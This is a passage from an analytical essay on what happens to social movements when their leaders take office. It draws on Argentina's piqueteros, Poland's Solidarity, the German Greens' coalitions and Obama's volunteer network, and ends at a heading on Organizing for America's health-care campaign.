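Javier Milei, a libertarian economist, became president in December 2023 after promising to end roadblocks. Within days his security minister ordered police to clear them, and the government warned that anyone who blocked a road would lose their benefits. It set up a telephone line for recipients to report organizations that made them march. It also held back food from community kitchens, many of which the movements ran, until a judge ordered it to present a plan for distributing what it had in storage.

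Potenciar Trabajo already paid participants directly into their bank accounts. The organizations drew their power from managing places and certifying participants' hours, which let leaders reward those who came to marches. In 2024 the government replaced the programme with two others and removed the organizations from that role. Prosecutors also pursued Belliboni and other Polo Obrero members over the use of public funds and the alleged coercion of recipients. Belliboni called the case political persecution.

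These measures affected organizations that had refused government posts as well as those that had accepted them. The Polo Obrero, which had never had a minister in government, lost the same control over its members' hours as the Movimiento Evita did.

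## Poland's Solidarity after its leaders took office

Argentina's piquetero leaders took posts in governments that politicians had formed without them, whereas in Poland an adviser to the trade union Solidarity became prime minister. Solidarity grew out of strikes in the Baltic shipyards in August 1980. Communist Poland allowed no opposition parties, so the union also attracted people who mainly wanted civil rights or national independence. *History and Current Developments of Trade Unionism in Poland* (Gardawski, Mrozowicki and Czarzasty, 2012) describes it as both a trade union and a civil movement.

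Solidarity's roles as an opposition movement and a trade union conflicted once it had won. It had wanted to end the communist system, but much of its strength as a union came from large state factories that depended on that system for orders and subsidies. Eurozine's *Goodbye Solidarity* describes industrial workers as the main victims of the economic transformation that Solidarity began.

### Membership before and after 1989

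Solidarity reported over 9 million members at its first national congress in October 1981. Its regions used their size to compete for influence, so the figure is probably too high. In a 1984 survey, 28% of adults said they had belonged, which corresponds to 6.6 to 8 million people. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and then banned the union. At most about 2 million people belonged to the underground organization in the mid-1980s.

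Solidarity had lost most of its 1981 base before anyone from the movement held office. The government legalized it again in April 1989, and more than two months later the Christian Science Monitor's *Solidarity in Decline* reported about 1.5 million members, half the number that had joined within three weeks in 1980. In one large mine near Katowice, 10% of the workers had signed up, compared with 70% eight years earlier. Organizers said people had become sceptical after a decade of frustration.

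Taking office at first brought Solidarity new members. Surveys by the Public Opinion Research Centre (CBOS) found that the share of adults who said they belonged to the union rose from 7% in May 1989 to 15% in November, three months after a Solidarity adviser became prime minister. Many of the newcomers joined for political reasons and had little interest in union work. Some respondents may also have counted their work for the Civic Committees, the local groups that campaigned for Solidarity's candidates, as membership. Solidarity's main rival was OPZZ, a union federation set up in 1984 under communist rule.

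| Year | Solidarity's own count | Solidarity members, % of adults (CBOS) | OPZZ members, % of adults (CBOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | no figure | 15 | 6 |
| 1991 | 2,246,119 | 10 | 6 |
| 1992 | 1,660,761 | 6 | 6 |
| 1993 | 1,507,084 | 5 | 3 |
| 1996 | 1,233,209 | 5 | 3 |
| 1997 | 1,118,229 | no survey | no survey |
| 1999 | 1,075,045 | 5 | 3 |
| 2000 | 1,018,439 | 4 | 3 |
| 2001 | 910,398 | 3 | 2 |
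| 2002 | 800,906 | 2 | 2 |
| 2005 | 721,356 | 3 | 2 |
| 2010 | 648,868 | 3 | 1 |

The surveys have a margin of error of three percentage points, so most of the changes after 1993 mean little on their own, but the fall from 15% to 6% in two years is too large to be sampling error. Solidarity's own count, which is more reliable than most unions' figures, fell by a third between 1991 and 1993.

### The protective umbrella

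The prime minister was Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic journalist who had advised the strikers in 1980. His finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, began a programme of rapid market reform on 1 January 1990. It freed most prices, cut subsidies to state firms and taxed firms that raised wages too quickly. Officially, Poland had no unemployment under communism, but by the end of 1993 about 16% of the workforce was unemployed.

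Solidarity's leaders decided to shield these reforms from strikes, a policy that Poles called the "protective umbrella". Gardawski and colleagues date it from 1989 to January 1992. Lech Wałęsa, the union's chairman, argued that "we cannot have a strong trade union until we have a strong economy". According to Eurofound's *Declining trade union density examined* (2002), he and his closest colleagues declared that the union should not increase its membership, because a large organization of industrial workers could hamper the reforms. This shocked many workers and put some off joining. The leaders had therefore accepted part of the membership loss in advance.

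The leaders also gave up on workers' self-management. The union's struggle in 1980 and 1981 had won workers' councils that could appoint a factory's manager, but the leaders now agreed to abolish the council of any firm the state privatized. Some regional leaders later called this a mistake. The union had expected reformers it knew personally to protect workers from the worst effects of the reforms. Gardawski and colleagues consider this expectation naive.

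Wałęsa had stayed out of Mazowiecki's government. During 1990 he attacked it for moving too slowly against the former communists, and both men ran for president. Wałęsa won 40% in the first round that November. Mazowiecki won 18% and finished behind Stanisław Tymiński, an almost unknown businessman who had returned from emigration. Wałęsa won the runoff in December and, as Infoplease's *Solidarity* notes, resigned his union post. Balcerowicz stayed on as finance minister for another year, so workers who had voted for their union's leader did not get a different economic policy.

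Solidarity gradually withdrew the "umbrella" of protection it had held over the government. In February 1991 the union's congress warned that the reform methods could lead to catastrophe, and in May the union held its first national protest. Green Left's *Solidarity closes government's umbrella* reported that falling membership and a wave of strikes had forced the leaders into a day of protest, and that marchers in Warsaw chanted slogans unrelated to their leaders' speeches. The newspaper is socialist and its witness belonged to a small revolutionary group, but Gardawski and colleagues also found that pressure from ordinary members set off most of the strikes of 1992.

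In January 1992 a new right-wing government raised energy prices without consulting the union, and Solidarity called a general strike. It lasted one hour, and most union members did not support it. Solidarity's leaders wanted to mobilize the members again but no longer could. South Africa's COSATU, which also had allies in power, managed a two-day strike against those allies' policies in 2001.

### Protest from 1989 to 1993

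Polish workers had not become passive. The best evidence is a record of protests that the political scientists Grzegorz Ekiert and Jan Kubik compiled from newspaper reports. *Contentious Politics in New Democracies* (2011) describes the method, which used six major newspapers each from Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the former East Germany. For each Polish protest, the researchers recorded details such as who took part, which organization led it and what the protesters demanded.

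Ekiert and Kubik (1998), in *Collective protest in post-communist Poland, 1989–1993*, found that the magnitude of protest increased over those five years. The number of protests need not have risen every year, since a few long strikes can count for more than many short pickets. Some of the increase may also reflect fuller newspaper coverage after the state abolished censorship in 1990. But only heavy under-reporting in 1989 could make a real decline look like a rise.

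Ekiert and Kubik also found that protesters had serious demands but mostly pressed them through established organizations and familiar methods, a pattern they call "institutionalized contentiousness". In their later book, *Rebellious Civil Society* (2001), they argue that organized protest had a powerful effect on the consolidation of Poland's democracy. *Civil Society in Poland after the Fall of Communism* (Ekiert, Kubik and Wenzel 2013) extended the record to twenty years and concluded that scholars had overstated the weakness of Polish civil society.

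Solidarity's membership and Polish protest moved in opposite directions between 1990 and 1993. In his doctoral thesis, Radomski examines strikes he calls "forgotten", including a sit-in at a car factory in Tychy in 1992 and a teachers' strike in 1993. Both took place under governments that had come out of Solidarity.

The union also turned against those governments. In May 1993 its members of parliament proposed the no-confidence vote that brought down Prime Minister Hanna Suchocka. In the election that followed, the Democratic Left Alliance (SLD), the successor to the Communist Party, returned to power, and the union's list fell just short of the 5% it needed for seats.

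### Ost's argument about anger

The American political scientist David Ost gives the best-known explanation of why the union failed to benefit from this discontent. According to Three Monkeys Online's review of his 2005 book, *The Defeat of Solidarity*, Ost argues that capitalism inevitably makes some people angry and that somebody will organize that anger. Unions can direct it into economic conflict and win workers better pay and conditions, but if they don't, right-wing radicals can turn it against people of other religions or ethnic groups.

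Solidarity's leaders had come to believe in the free market even before 1989, so they would not treat workers' anger as a conflict between employees and owners. In *Defeat of Solidarity*, Ost describes them as first ignoring the workers, then fearing them and finally trying to marginalize them. Workers rejected these liberal leaders, and right-wing nationalists took control of the union. His evidence comes from years of fieldwork in Polish factory towns and scores of interviews with workers, labour activists and politicians.

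The protest record fits the first half of Ost's argument better than the second. Císař and Vráblíková's *National protest agenda and the dimensionality of party politics* cites Ekiert and Kubik's work as evidence that protest in Poland is usually strongly economic, with demands for redistribution and social policy. Polish workers evidently knew that their grievances were economic, even if their leaders preferred to talk about other things. The 1993 election also fits Ost's argument poorly, since voters angry about the reforms turned first to the post-communist left, which promised to soften the reforms, and only later to the nationalist right.

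In *Kneeling at the Altar of (Il-)liberalism*, a critical review of Ost's book and another about unemployment, Vanhuysse (2008) argues that reform politics in the region had by then entered a second stage, in which unemployment and labour anger still mattered. If so, the workers' defeat in the early 1990s was less final than Ost's title suggests. Ost can reply that he was explaining who led the angry workers, and that by the late 1990s Solidarity was leading them into a right-wing alliance.

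### Solidarity Electoral Action

Marian Krzaklewski, the union's new chairman, assembled the alliance Solidarity Electoral Action (AWS) from dozens of small right-wing parties. The Wilson Center's *Solidarity's Revival and Polish Politics* reports that he blamed the "destructive diffusion" of the parties descended from Solidarity for leaving former communists in control of the country. As reported there, his case for AWS was about political unity, not wages or jobs.

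AWS won the 1997 election with about 34% of the vote and governed with the liberal Freedom Union. Balcerowicz became finance minister again. The government reformed public administration, schools, health care and pensions all at once. Krzaklewski took no ministry, but he led both the union and the alliance's members of parliament, and Poles called him an unofficial "super prime minister". His role made it hard for union members to see the reforms as someone else's policy.

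The government became very unpopular, and Krzaklewski lost heavily in the presidential election of 2000. RFE/RL reported that the alliance then crumbled and some of its politicians left for two new parties, Civic Platform and Law and Justice. Rojčík (2003), in *Volební akce Solidarita*, attributes the collapse partly to an imperfect federal structure that never settled how so many parties would share power. In the September 2001 election, AWS won 5.6% of the vote and lost all 201 of its seats. Shortly before the election, the union's congress had declared that the union would withdraw from direct involvement in parliamentary politics.

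At the next congress, in September 2002, most delegates blamed Krzaklewski for neglecting workers in favour of politics. Eurofound's *NSZZ Solidarność trade union holds 15-th congress* (2002) reports that his supporters asked delegates not to look for culprits, pointing out that many union leaders had backed the political strategy, particularly those who later got prominent government jobs. After three inconclusive rounds of voting, the delegates replaced Krzaklewski as chairman with his own deputy, Janusz Śniadek.

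The timing of the membership losses only partly supports the delegates. Solidarity lost less than 1% of its members in 1998, AWS's first full year in government, and about 5% in 2000. The steepest losses were 11% in 2001, as the alliance collapsed, and 12% in 2002, after it had lost office. Unemployment had roughly doubled since 1998. The reforms probably drove some members away, but a recession that cut jobs in the union's strongest industries would have reduced membership under any government.

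### Law and Justice

The union's withdrawal from party politics did not last. In 2005 its congress endorsed Lech Kaczyński, the Law and Justice candidate, for president, and in 2010 its national commission endorsed his brother Jarosław. Piotr Duda, who became chairman that October, seemed at first to want more distance from parties, but the union supported the Law and Justice candidate again in 2015. By then Śniadek had become a member of parliament for the party.

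This alliance differed from AWS because the union supported a party it did not run. Law and Justice, which governed from 2015 to 2023, lowered the retirement age and restricted Sunday trading, as Solidarity had demanded. These policies suggest that the nationalist right met some of workers' economic demands as well as redirecting their anger.

The alliance still seems to have restrained the union. In April 2019 Solidarity's education section signed a pay agreement with the government on the eve of a national teachers' strike, and its two main rivals went on strike without it. The union's membership had held up fairly well through the earlier endorsements, falling by about 10% between 2005 and 2010, compared with 21% between 2000 and 2002.

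### Privatization, closures and private firms

Gardawski and colleagues give two explanations for the collapse in union membership in the early 1990s. One is that workers became disillusioned with a union that protected reforms that hurt them. The other is privatization, the decline of heavy industry and the growth of private firms.

There is a strong case that, over the long run, changes in where Poles worked weakened the unions. Research from 1998 found unions in every state or municipal enterprise with more than 250 employees and in every large privatized one. Only about 5% of new Polish-owned firms had a union, even among the large ones, and their employers were often hostile to unions. The law also required at least ten employees to form a company union, and about 40% of employed people worked in smaller firms. As jobs moved from steelworks to small shops, unions would have lost members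 whoever was in government, and unions lost members across post-communist Europe.

Privatization explains the decline in the first years less well. Most large factories still belonged to the state in 1992, and the 1998 research found that privatized ones kept their unions. Job losses came sooner but were too small to account for the drop in membership. The CBOS surveys imply that Solidarity lost about 2.7 million members between 1990 and 1993. That is nearly as many people as were unemployed in the whole country at the end of that period, and many of the unemployed had never belonged to the union.

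The rival federation OPZZ offers a rough comparison because it faced the same economy but did not shield the reforms from opposition. Between 1990 and 1992, the share of adults who belonged to OPZZ stayed at 6%, while Solidarity's share fell from 15% to 6%. This suggests that Solidarity lost many members because of its role in government. The comparison overstates the effect, however, because OPZZ had already lost most of its nominal members in 1989, while Solidarity still had many recent recruits who had joined for political reasons.

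Over the longer period, OPZZ did no better. By the federations' own figures, it shrank to less than a quarter of its size between 1991 and 2011, while Solidarity shrank to less than a third. OPZZ's figures are unreliable, and it had its own allies in government from 1993 to 1997, so it is an imperfect example of a union that stayed out of government. Most likely, Solidarity's protective umbrella over the government made its early losses much faster, while changes in the economy account for most of the later decline.

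Union strategy still made some difference in private firms. From the late 1990s, a Solidarity unit that borrowed methods from American unions set up branches in six foreign-owned supermarket chains and organized workers at an Opel car plant in Gliwice. Solidarity's banking and commerce section grew from 16,421 members in 2006 to 20,077 in 2011. That year the union's total membership rose for the first time since 1989.

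## The German Greens in coalition and the vote losses of junior partners

The German Greens had less control in government than Solidarity's leaders, who ran the governments whose reforms hurt their own members. The Greens entered national government in October 1998 with 6.7% of the vote, as the junior partner of a Social Democratic Party (SPD) six times their size.

Activists from local citizens' groups, the peace movement and the campaigns against nuclear power had founded the Greens in January 1980. In the early 1980s the peace movement brought hundreds of thousands of people out to protest against new American missiles. Petra Kelly, one of the party's founders, called it an "anti-party party", and its first deputies in the Bundestag, the national parliament, were supposed to hand over their seats halfway through the term. By 1998 the party had governed with the SPD in several states and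 had grown used to compromise.

The anti-nuclear and peace groups remained independent of the party, and many of their activists voted Green without joining. Holding office could therefore affect both party members and movement activists, and the two reacted differently.

### Kosovo and the Bielefeld conference

Joschka Fischer became foreign minister and Jürgen Trittin environment minister in Gerhard Schröder's new government. The Greens' 1998 programme had rejected combat missions, but on 24 March 1999 German aircraft joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, the first time German forces had fought since 1945. Peace groups wanted the bombing to stop and Germany to withdraw. Fischer defended the war as the only way left to stop Serbian forces from driving out Kosovo's Albanians.

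The party held a special conference at Bielefeld on 13 May. Demonstrators tried to block the entrance, and someone inside threw a bag of red paint at Fischer, damaging his eardrum. He told the delegates that he had learned "never again war", but also "never again Auschwitz". They voted 444 to 318 for the leadership's motion, which called for a temporary pause in the bombing, over one demanding a permanent end.

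Some opponents of the war then left the party. In Hamburg, five Green members of the state parliament resigned from the party's group and formed their own, called Regenbogen ("Rainbow"). But national membership fell by less than 5% during 1999, and the street protests never approached the size of those in the early 1980s. The expulsions in Kosovo appalled many pacifists and divided the movement, so the Greens' presence in government is only one possible reason the protests stayed small.

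### The nuclear phase-out and the trains to Gorleben

Anti-nuclear groups wanted all 19 German reactors closed at once. In June 2000 the government instead reached an agreement with the electricity companies. Each reactor could generate a fixed amount of electricity, based on a working life of 32 years, and the last would close in about 2021. In return, the government promised not to disrupt the reactors' operation. A Green party conference approved the agreement within two weeks. Many anti-nuclear groups rejected it because they thought it guaranteed the companies two more decades of business.

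The quarrel sharpened over Gorleben, a village in Lower Saxony with a storage hall for radioactive waste. In the 1990s thousands of protesters had tried to block each delivery. Angela Merkel, as environment minister in the previous government, halted the transports in 1998 after inspectors found contaminated containers. They resumed in March 2001 under Trittin, who argued that Germany had to take back its waste from the French reprocessing plant, and that Greens had no reason to block these trains now that the phase-out was agreed.

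A Green minister had asked for restraint, but Greens from the district around Gorleben protested anyway, alongside thousands of others. The local base had its own organizations and had been fighting the site since 1977. A few activists fixed themselves to concrete under the rails and held up the train for most of a day.

### The Afghanistan vote

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Schröder asked the Bundestag to approve up to 3,900 soldiers for the American-led campaign against terrorism. Peace groups and many Green branches opposed the war in Afghanistan. Eight Green deputies announced they would vote against the deployment. The opposition would have supplied the missing votes, but Schröder wanted a majority from his own coalition, so he tied the decision to a vote of confidence.

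If all eight had voted no, the government would have fallen. They split four and four, and on 16 November the coalition won with 336 votes, two more than it needed. A party conference in Rostock backed the deployment about a week later.

One of the four who voted no, Hans-Christian Ströbele, failed to get a safe place on the party's list for the 2002 election. He ran in a Berlin constituency instead and became the first Green to win one. In February 2003 about half a million people marched in Berlin against the coming invasion of Iraq, and Green ministers marched with them, because this time the government opposed the war too. The peace movement could evidently still mobilize while the Greens held office, though it is less clear that it could have mobilized against them.

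### Members, state elections and the national vote

By the party's own count, the Greens had about 51,800 members at the end of 1998, 43,900 at the end of 2002 and 45,100 at the end of 2005. They lost 15% of their members in their first term. Over the same four years, the SPD lost about 10% and the Christian Democrats (CDU), who were in opposition, about 5%. If the CDU's loss reflects the general decline in party membership, that decline explains perhaps a third of the Greens' loss. It may explain more, because the Greens had gained nearly 3,000 members during 1998, an election year.

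Germany's federal system allows a comparison of state election results. The table covers elections in the western states, including Berlin, from the Greens' entry into national government to the end of 2001, except Berlin's early second election in October 2001.

| State election | Greens' role in the state | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1999 | government | 11.2% | 7.2% |
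| Bremen, 1999 | opposition | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Saarland, 1999 | opposition | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Berlin, 1999 | opposition | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Schleswig-Holstein, 2000 | government | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2000 | government | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Baden-Württemberg, 2001 | opposition | 12.1% | 7.7% |
| Rhineland-Palatinate, 2001 | opposition | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Hamburg, 2001 | government | 13.9% | 8.6% |

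On average, the party lost about a third of its vote share both in states where it held office and in states where it did not. The cause was therefore most likely something all the state branches shared, and the national coalition is the obvious candidate. The losses did not last, and in 2003 and 2004 the party gained vote share in Hesse, Bavaria and Hamburg while it was still governing nationally.

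The Greens' share of the national vote rose from 6.7% in 1998 to 8.6% in 2002 and was 8.1% in 2005, when the coalition lost its majority. The party lost members over those seven years.

### Did anti-nuclear protest recover?

Anti-nuclear protest stayed modest for about three years after the Greens left national office in November 2005, which suggests that loyalty to the party had not been holding the movement back. Merkel, the new chancellor, governed with the SPD and left the phase-out law in place.

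Protest grew when the nuclear phase-out law came under threat. In September 2009, shortly before an election that the CDU and the Free Democrats (FDP) won after promising to keep reactors running longer, organizers counted 50,000 demonstrators in Berlin. In April 2010 more than 100,000 people formed a human chain between two nuclear plants near Hamburg. That autumn the new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, and the next waste transport to Gorleben met the largest protests in the site's history. Trittin was among the politicians who visited. On 26 March 2011, two weeks after the Fukushima accident in Japan, organizers counted 250,000 marchers in four cities. The Greens won 24.2% in Baden-Württemberg the next day and soon led a state government for the first time. In June the Bundestag voted to close the last reactors by the end of 2022.

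Large anti-nuclear protests returned in 2009 and 2010, when the phase-out law was under threat. This timing suggests that the law was the main reason for the earlier quiet. The Green ministers had won enough of what the movement wanted that fewer people saw a need to march. Fukushima cannot explain the revival, because the disaster happened later. Local groups had also stayed in practice by protesting against the waste trains almost every year, under both Green and other ministers.

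### The coalition of 2021 and Lützerath

The Greens joined their second national coalition in December 2021, with the SPD and the FDP. Their co-leader Robert Habeck became minister for economic affairs and climate. At the time, climate activists were occupying Lützerath, a hamlet in North Rhine-Westphalia at the edge of an open-pit coal mine owned by the energy company RWE. They argued that Germany could not meet its climate commitments if RWE burned the coal underneath.

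In October 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Habeck and the state's Green economy minister, Mona Neubaur, announced an agreement with RWE. The company would stop burning coal in the region in 2030 instead of 2038 and spare five other villages, but it could demolish Lützerath. A Green conference that month narrowly rejected a call to suspend the clearance. Police cleared the site in January 2023. Police estimated that 15,000 people demonstrated nearby, while organizers put the number at 35,000. Activists also protested at Green party offices. Luisa Neubauer, a Green member and the best-known German figure in the school strike movement Fridays for Future, was among the critics.

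As at Gorleben, the protest went ahead despite Green ministers, but the wider climate movement was shrinking. Fridays for Future claimed 1.4 million participants across Germany in September 2019, 620,000 in September 2021 and 220,000 in March 2023. More than half of that decline came before the Greens took office, over a period that included the pandemic. Their entry into government could have caused only the later part, for which the war and high energy prices are strong rival explanations.

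The Greens' membership stayed near 125,000 from 2021 to 2023. In September 2024 the whole national executive of the party's youth organization resigned and announced that it was leaving the Greens, complaining of too many compromises. After the coalition broke up that November, new members joined and the total passed 150,000. The Greens' vote fell from 14.7% to 11.6% in the election of February 2025, and the polling firm Infratest dimap estimated that about 700,000 of their former voters went to the Left Party. Their coalition partners lost a larger proportion of their vote, with the SPD, which had held the chancellorship, losing more than a third of its share and the FDP more than half.

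### How much junior partners lose

*Helping or Hurting?* (Klüver and Spoon, 2020) provides the best-known estimate of the votes parties lose as junior partners. It compares how 307 parties in 28 European countries fared in 219 elections from 1972 to 2017 after serving as junior partners, leading a government or sitting in opposition. It also includes a case study of why voters turned away.

In their summary for the political science site Good Authority, they report that junior partners lose an average of 17 percent of the vote at the next election compared with senior partners. Aaskoven and Martin (2025), in *Coalition government and the electoral consequences of legislative organization*, cite the same study as finding that junior partners receive "about 6% fewer votes" than senior ones, but they don't say what the 6% is a percentage of.

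The average loss of 17 percent is almost certainly relative to a party's own vote, so a party on 8% would lose about 1.4 points. The average can't be 17 percentage points, because many junior partners never win that much of the vote. The summary also describes the Danish Liberal Alliance as having lost nearly 70 percent when its share fell from 7.5% to 2.3%, a loss of about five points.

The 6% is harder to interpret. It might be a relative figure from a different calculation. Or it might be the gap in points between the two kinds of party, since six points is about 17 percent of the 35% that a prime minister's party might typically win, but that match could be a coincidence and neither text confirms it. It can't be the average number of points a small party loses by joining a coalition either, because a six-point loss would nearly wipe out a party on 8%.

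Both figures also compare junior partners with the prime minister's party. That is the wrong comparison for a small party deciding whether to join a coalition, because it cannot choose to lead the government and its alternative is opposition. The gap between junior partners and opposition parties is much smaller, with opposition parties receiving on average 3 percent more votes. If that is also a relative figure, a party on 8% would lose about a quarter of a percentage point by joining.

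Even this difference may partly reflect which parties join governments. A small party is most useful to a larger one after a good election, and parties often fall back after a good election whether or not they are in government. The average also hides wide variation. Aaskoven and Martin cite earlier work by Rose and Mackie, who found that in 64 percent of cases at least one coalition partner gained while another lost.

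Debus, Imre and Bäck (2026), in *The cost of compromise*, studied members instead of votes, using counts for every German state party between 1990 and 2023. Junior partners lost significantly more members than parties that governed alone, and governing parties tended to lose members when the coalition was more divided on economic issues. The comparison with parties that governed alone is of little use for the Greens, who have never governed a state alone, and it does not show whether they would have kept more members in opposition.

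### Why voters punish them

Klüver and Spoon give two reasons why junior partners lose votes. First, a junior partner cannot carry out much of what it promised. The FDP, for example, campaigned in 2009 on a major tax reform and never delivered it. Second, voters have trouble telling the junior partner's policies from the prime minister's, so they see no reason to vote for the less powerful party.

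Separate evidence supports the second reason. Fortunato and Adams (2015), in *How Voters' Perceptions of Junior Coalition Partners Depend on the Prime Minister's Position*, found that Europeans revise their view of a junior partner's left–right position to match that of the prime minister's party, but not the reverse. This is a particular risk for parties that depend on a distinctive profile, as the Greens did.

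Fortunato (2015), in *Cabinet participation erodes the distinctiveness of junior coalition partners' 'brand'*, applies the idea to Britain's Liberal Democrats, who lost 48 of their 56 seats in 2015 after five years in coalition with the Conservatives. He denies that such losses are inevitable. Aaskoven and Martin cite research showing that the party's poll ratings dropped almost as soon as the coalition formed, before voters could have judged what it achieved in office. This timing suggests that many supporters objected to the deal itself, a more immediate cause than blurred perceptions of the party.

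Aaskoven and Martin studied 36 European and other OECD countries from 1990 to 2019 and found that strong parliamentary committees were associated with smaller vote losses for junior partners and larger ones for the prime minister's party. They attribute this to committees letting a junior partner's deputies stay visible by publicly amending government bills without breaking cabinet unity. The Bundestag's committees are usually counted among the stronger ones, which may have helped the Greens.

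### Leaving, or never joining

A junior partner can also make its position clear by leaving. In *Serious Conflicts with Benign Outcomes?*, So (2023) found that junior partners gain votes when a government ends over a policy dispute, particularly one between the coalition parties. Her example is Norway's Center Party, which left a coalition in 1990 over European integration and gained 10.27 points at the next election. She notes that its departure may not have been the only cause, since the country was heading for a referendum on joining the European Union, in which most voters rejected membership.

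The German coalition that broke up in November 2024 did not follow this pattern. Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed the FDP's leader from his cabinet in a dispute over the budget and the economy, and the FDP then lost all its seats in the Bundestag. Leaving over policy probably helps a junior partner only if voters believe policy was the reason, and the press had reported that the FDP planned the break in advance.

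Parties that support a government from outside in return for concessions can still share the blame for its record. *Punishing the pseudo‐opposition* (Hjermitslev 2023) tested this with election surveys from countries that had minority governments. Voters who thought the government had done a bad job rated its outside supporters 2.3 points lower on an 11-point scale than satisfied voters did. The gap for junior partners was 1.6 points. Dissatisfied voters punished the two kinds of party about equally at the ballot box.

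In *Hitting the Sweet Spot?*, Thürk and Klüver (2025) found that parties that openly declared their support for a government from outside, without signing anything, did better than junior partners in 304 elections in 31 countries since 1980. Outside supporters with a written contract did not, which Thürk and Klüver attribute to voters noticing the contract. Hjermitslev measures how dissatisfied voters react, while Thürk and Klüver measure overall results, so a party may lose the dissatisfied and still do better overall. For a movement, the arrangement that loses the fewest votes therefore also gives it the weakest hold on the government, because there is no document to enforce.

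The difference between leading a coalition and being its junior partner also appears in state governments. *The costs and benefits of governing in a multi-level system* (2024) examined the SPD's results in more than 100 German state elections since 1990. Governing a state helped the party only when it led the government, and leading one could reduce the votes it lost by governing nationally. Being the junior partner at both levels may have deepened its losses. Consistent with this, the Greens' vote share in Baden-Württemberg rose from 24.2% in 2011 to 30.3% in 2016 and 32.6% in 2021 while a popular Green headed the state government.

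### Why the Greens did better in 2002 and 2005

In 2002 the Greens increased their vote share by more than a quarter, whereas the average junior partner lost votes. Some of the reasons were specific to that year. Fischer was one of the most popular politicians in the country, Schröder had refused to join an invasion of Iraq, and floods along the Elbe in August had put the environment back in the news. In 2005 the Greens slipped by only half a point, while the SPD lost more than four. Voters who disliked the government's cuts to unemployment benefits blamed the chancellor's party.

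The ministries the Greens held may matter more for other parties. In *The Cost of Coalition Compromise*, Greene, Henceroth and Jensen found that voters in 11 European democracies between 1966 and 2002 rewarded a junior partner for holding the ministry most important to its platform. The Greens held the environment ministry throughout the coalition and, from 2001, also a ministry for consumer protection and agriculture. They could point to the nuclear phase-out law and to a law of 2000 that guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, so the usual complaint that nobody can see what the junior partner achieved applied to them less than to most.

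Their supporters may also have been more tolerant of compromise. Petrov (2026), in *Small parties and party coalitions in Europe*, studied 12 countries from 2008 to 2025 and found that green and radical-left parties more often gained from coalitions, while small right-wing and left-liberal parties more often lost. He suggests that parties with committed but pragmatic voters do better than those that attract protest votes. The study begins after Fischer left office, so it can support this explanation for the 2002 and 2005 elections only by analogy.

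Ireland's case shows that neither being a Green party nor holding particular ministries reliably protects a junior partner from losing votes. The Irish Green Party, with six seats, joined a government led by the centrist Fianna Fáil in 2007 and held the environment and energy ministries. A banking crisis followed in 2008, and in 2010 the government had to accept an international bailout. In the February 2011 election, the Greens fell from 4.7% to 1.8% of the vote and lost every seat. Fianna Fáil's share fell by almost the same proportion, from 41.6% to 17.4%, so the Greens' collapse owed more to the economy than to their being the smaller partner.

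The party rebuilt itself in opposition and won 12 seats in 2020. It then governed with the two large centrist parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, and again held the ministry for climate policy. In 2024 it lost 11 of those seats, as Aaskoven and Martin report, while both larger partners gained. Economic collapse cannot explain that result, so it is a much better example of a party losing votes because it governed as a junior partner.

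## Obama's campaign network, Podemos and the Aam Aadmi Party in office

The activists around Gorleben could block waste trains under a Green minister because their groups had never belonged to his party. Barack Obama's volunteers had no such separate organization. They had joined a campaign to elect him, and after he won the presidency in November 2008, his staff had to find them something to do or let them go. The leaders of Podemos in Spain and the Aam Aadmi Party in India also relied on volunteers, many recruited from street protests, and had to decide how much say the volunteers would keep.

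### The size of Obama's network

By election day, Obama's campaign had 13 million email addresses, three million donors and two million active members of My.BarackObama.com, a site where supporters could set up their own groups and events. Micah Sifry, a journalist who had followed the campaign's online organizing since the primaries, reported these figures in *Obama's Lost Army*, a 2017 article in The New Republic.

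Most of the 13 million had only signed up for email. Marshall Ganz, a Harvard lecturer and former farm workers' organizer who helped train the campaign's staff and volunteers, gave a better measure of the base in *Organizing Obama* (2009). He wrote that the campaign had trained some 3,000 full-time organizers and engaged about 1.5 million people in coordinated volunteer work. The basic unit was a neighbourhood team whose members had defined roles, including one person in charge of data. Headquarters set the goals and gave the teams access to its voter file, and the better-run states let the teams decide how to meet those goals. In South Carolina, organizers had held about 400 house meetings by October 2007, which became the foundation for 15,000 election-day volunteers.

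### The plan for an independent organization

In July 2008 Christopher Edley, a law professor who advised Obama, held a conference call with technology executives about how to keep the movement going after a victory. He and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, then drafted a plan called Movement 2.0. They proposed a tax-exempt body, provisionally named Americans for Obama, that would operate outside the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national office. Its members would campaign for Obama's agenda and help shape it. Edley's team asked for permission to raise $250,000 to get started.

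The plan stalled when it reached the campaign's political consultants in August. Paul Tewes, who was running the DNC for Obama, wrote that "as a lover of 'Party' I really don't like this." By October the transition team had rewritten the plan so that all of Obama's political work would go through the DNC. Edley says he had no part in the new version and still doesn't know whether Obama ever heard about the original.

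Sifry and Edley plausibly think the consultants mainly wanted to keep control. Earlier that summer, more than 20,000 supporters had used the campaign's own site to protest against Obama's change of position on warrantless surveillance, and an independent organization could have organized similar protests against him as president. But the advisers also had a practical problem, because the White House could not legally hold the campaign's email list, so somebody else had to. After the election the choice was between a free-standing group that could put pressure on Congress, favored by deputy campaign manager Steve Hildebrand, and a network inside the DNC, favored by campaign manager David Plouffe.

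Plouffe had reason to doubt his own option of working through the party. He had considered asking volunteers to do so during the campaign, but feared losing up to 20% of them, since many were independents and some were Republicans. Washington Monthly's *The Party of Obama* (2010), which quotes this from his memoir, also gives the best argument against Hildebrand's option of an independent pressure group. Affection for Obama and the wish to win an election had united the volunteers more than any policy had, so such a group might have lost many of them too.

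Three days after the election, Obama told Plouffe that he wanted supporters "pushing from the grassroots on Washington". Plouffe then emailed a survey to the whole list. Of the 550,000 people who answered, 86% wanted to help pass legislation, 68% wanted to help elect state and local candidates, and more than 50,000 said they would like to run for office. The respondents were only about 4% of the list and presumably its keenest members, but there were enough of them to form a large organization. In late December, Plouffe and a few senior staff decided to put the network inside the DNC under the name Organizing for America (OFA), and Obama agreed. Two of the campaign's field directors, Mitch Stewart and Jeremy Bird, ran it. Bird says nobody had shown them the Movement 2.0 documents.

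### Organizing for America in the health-care fight

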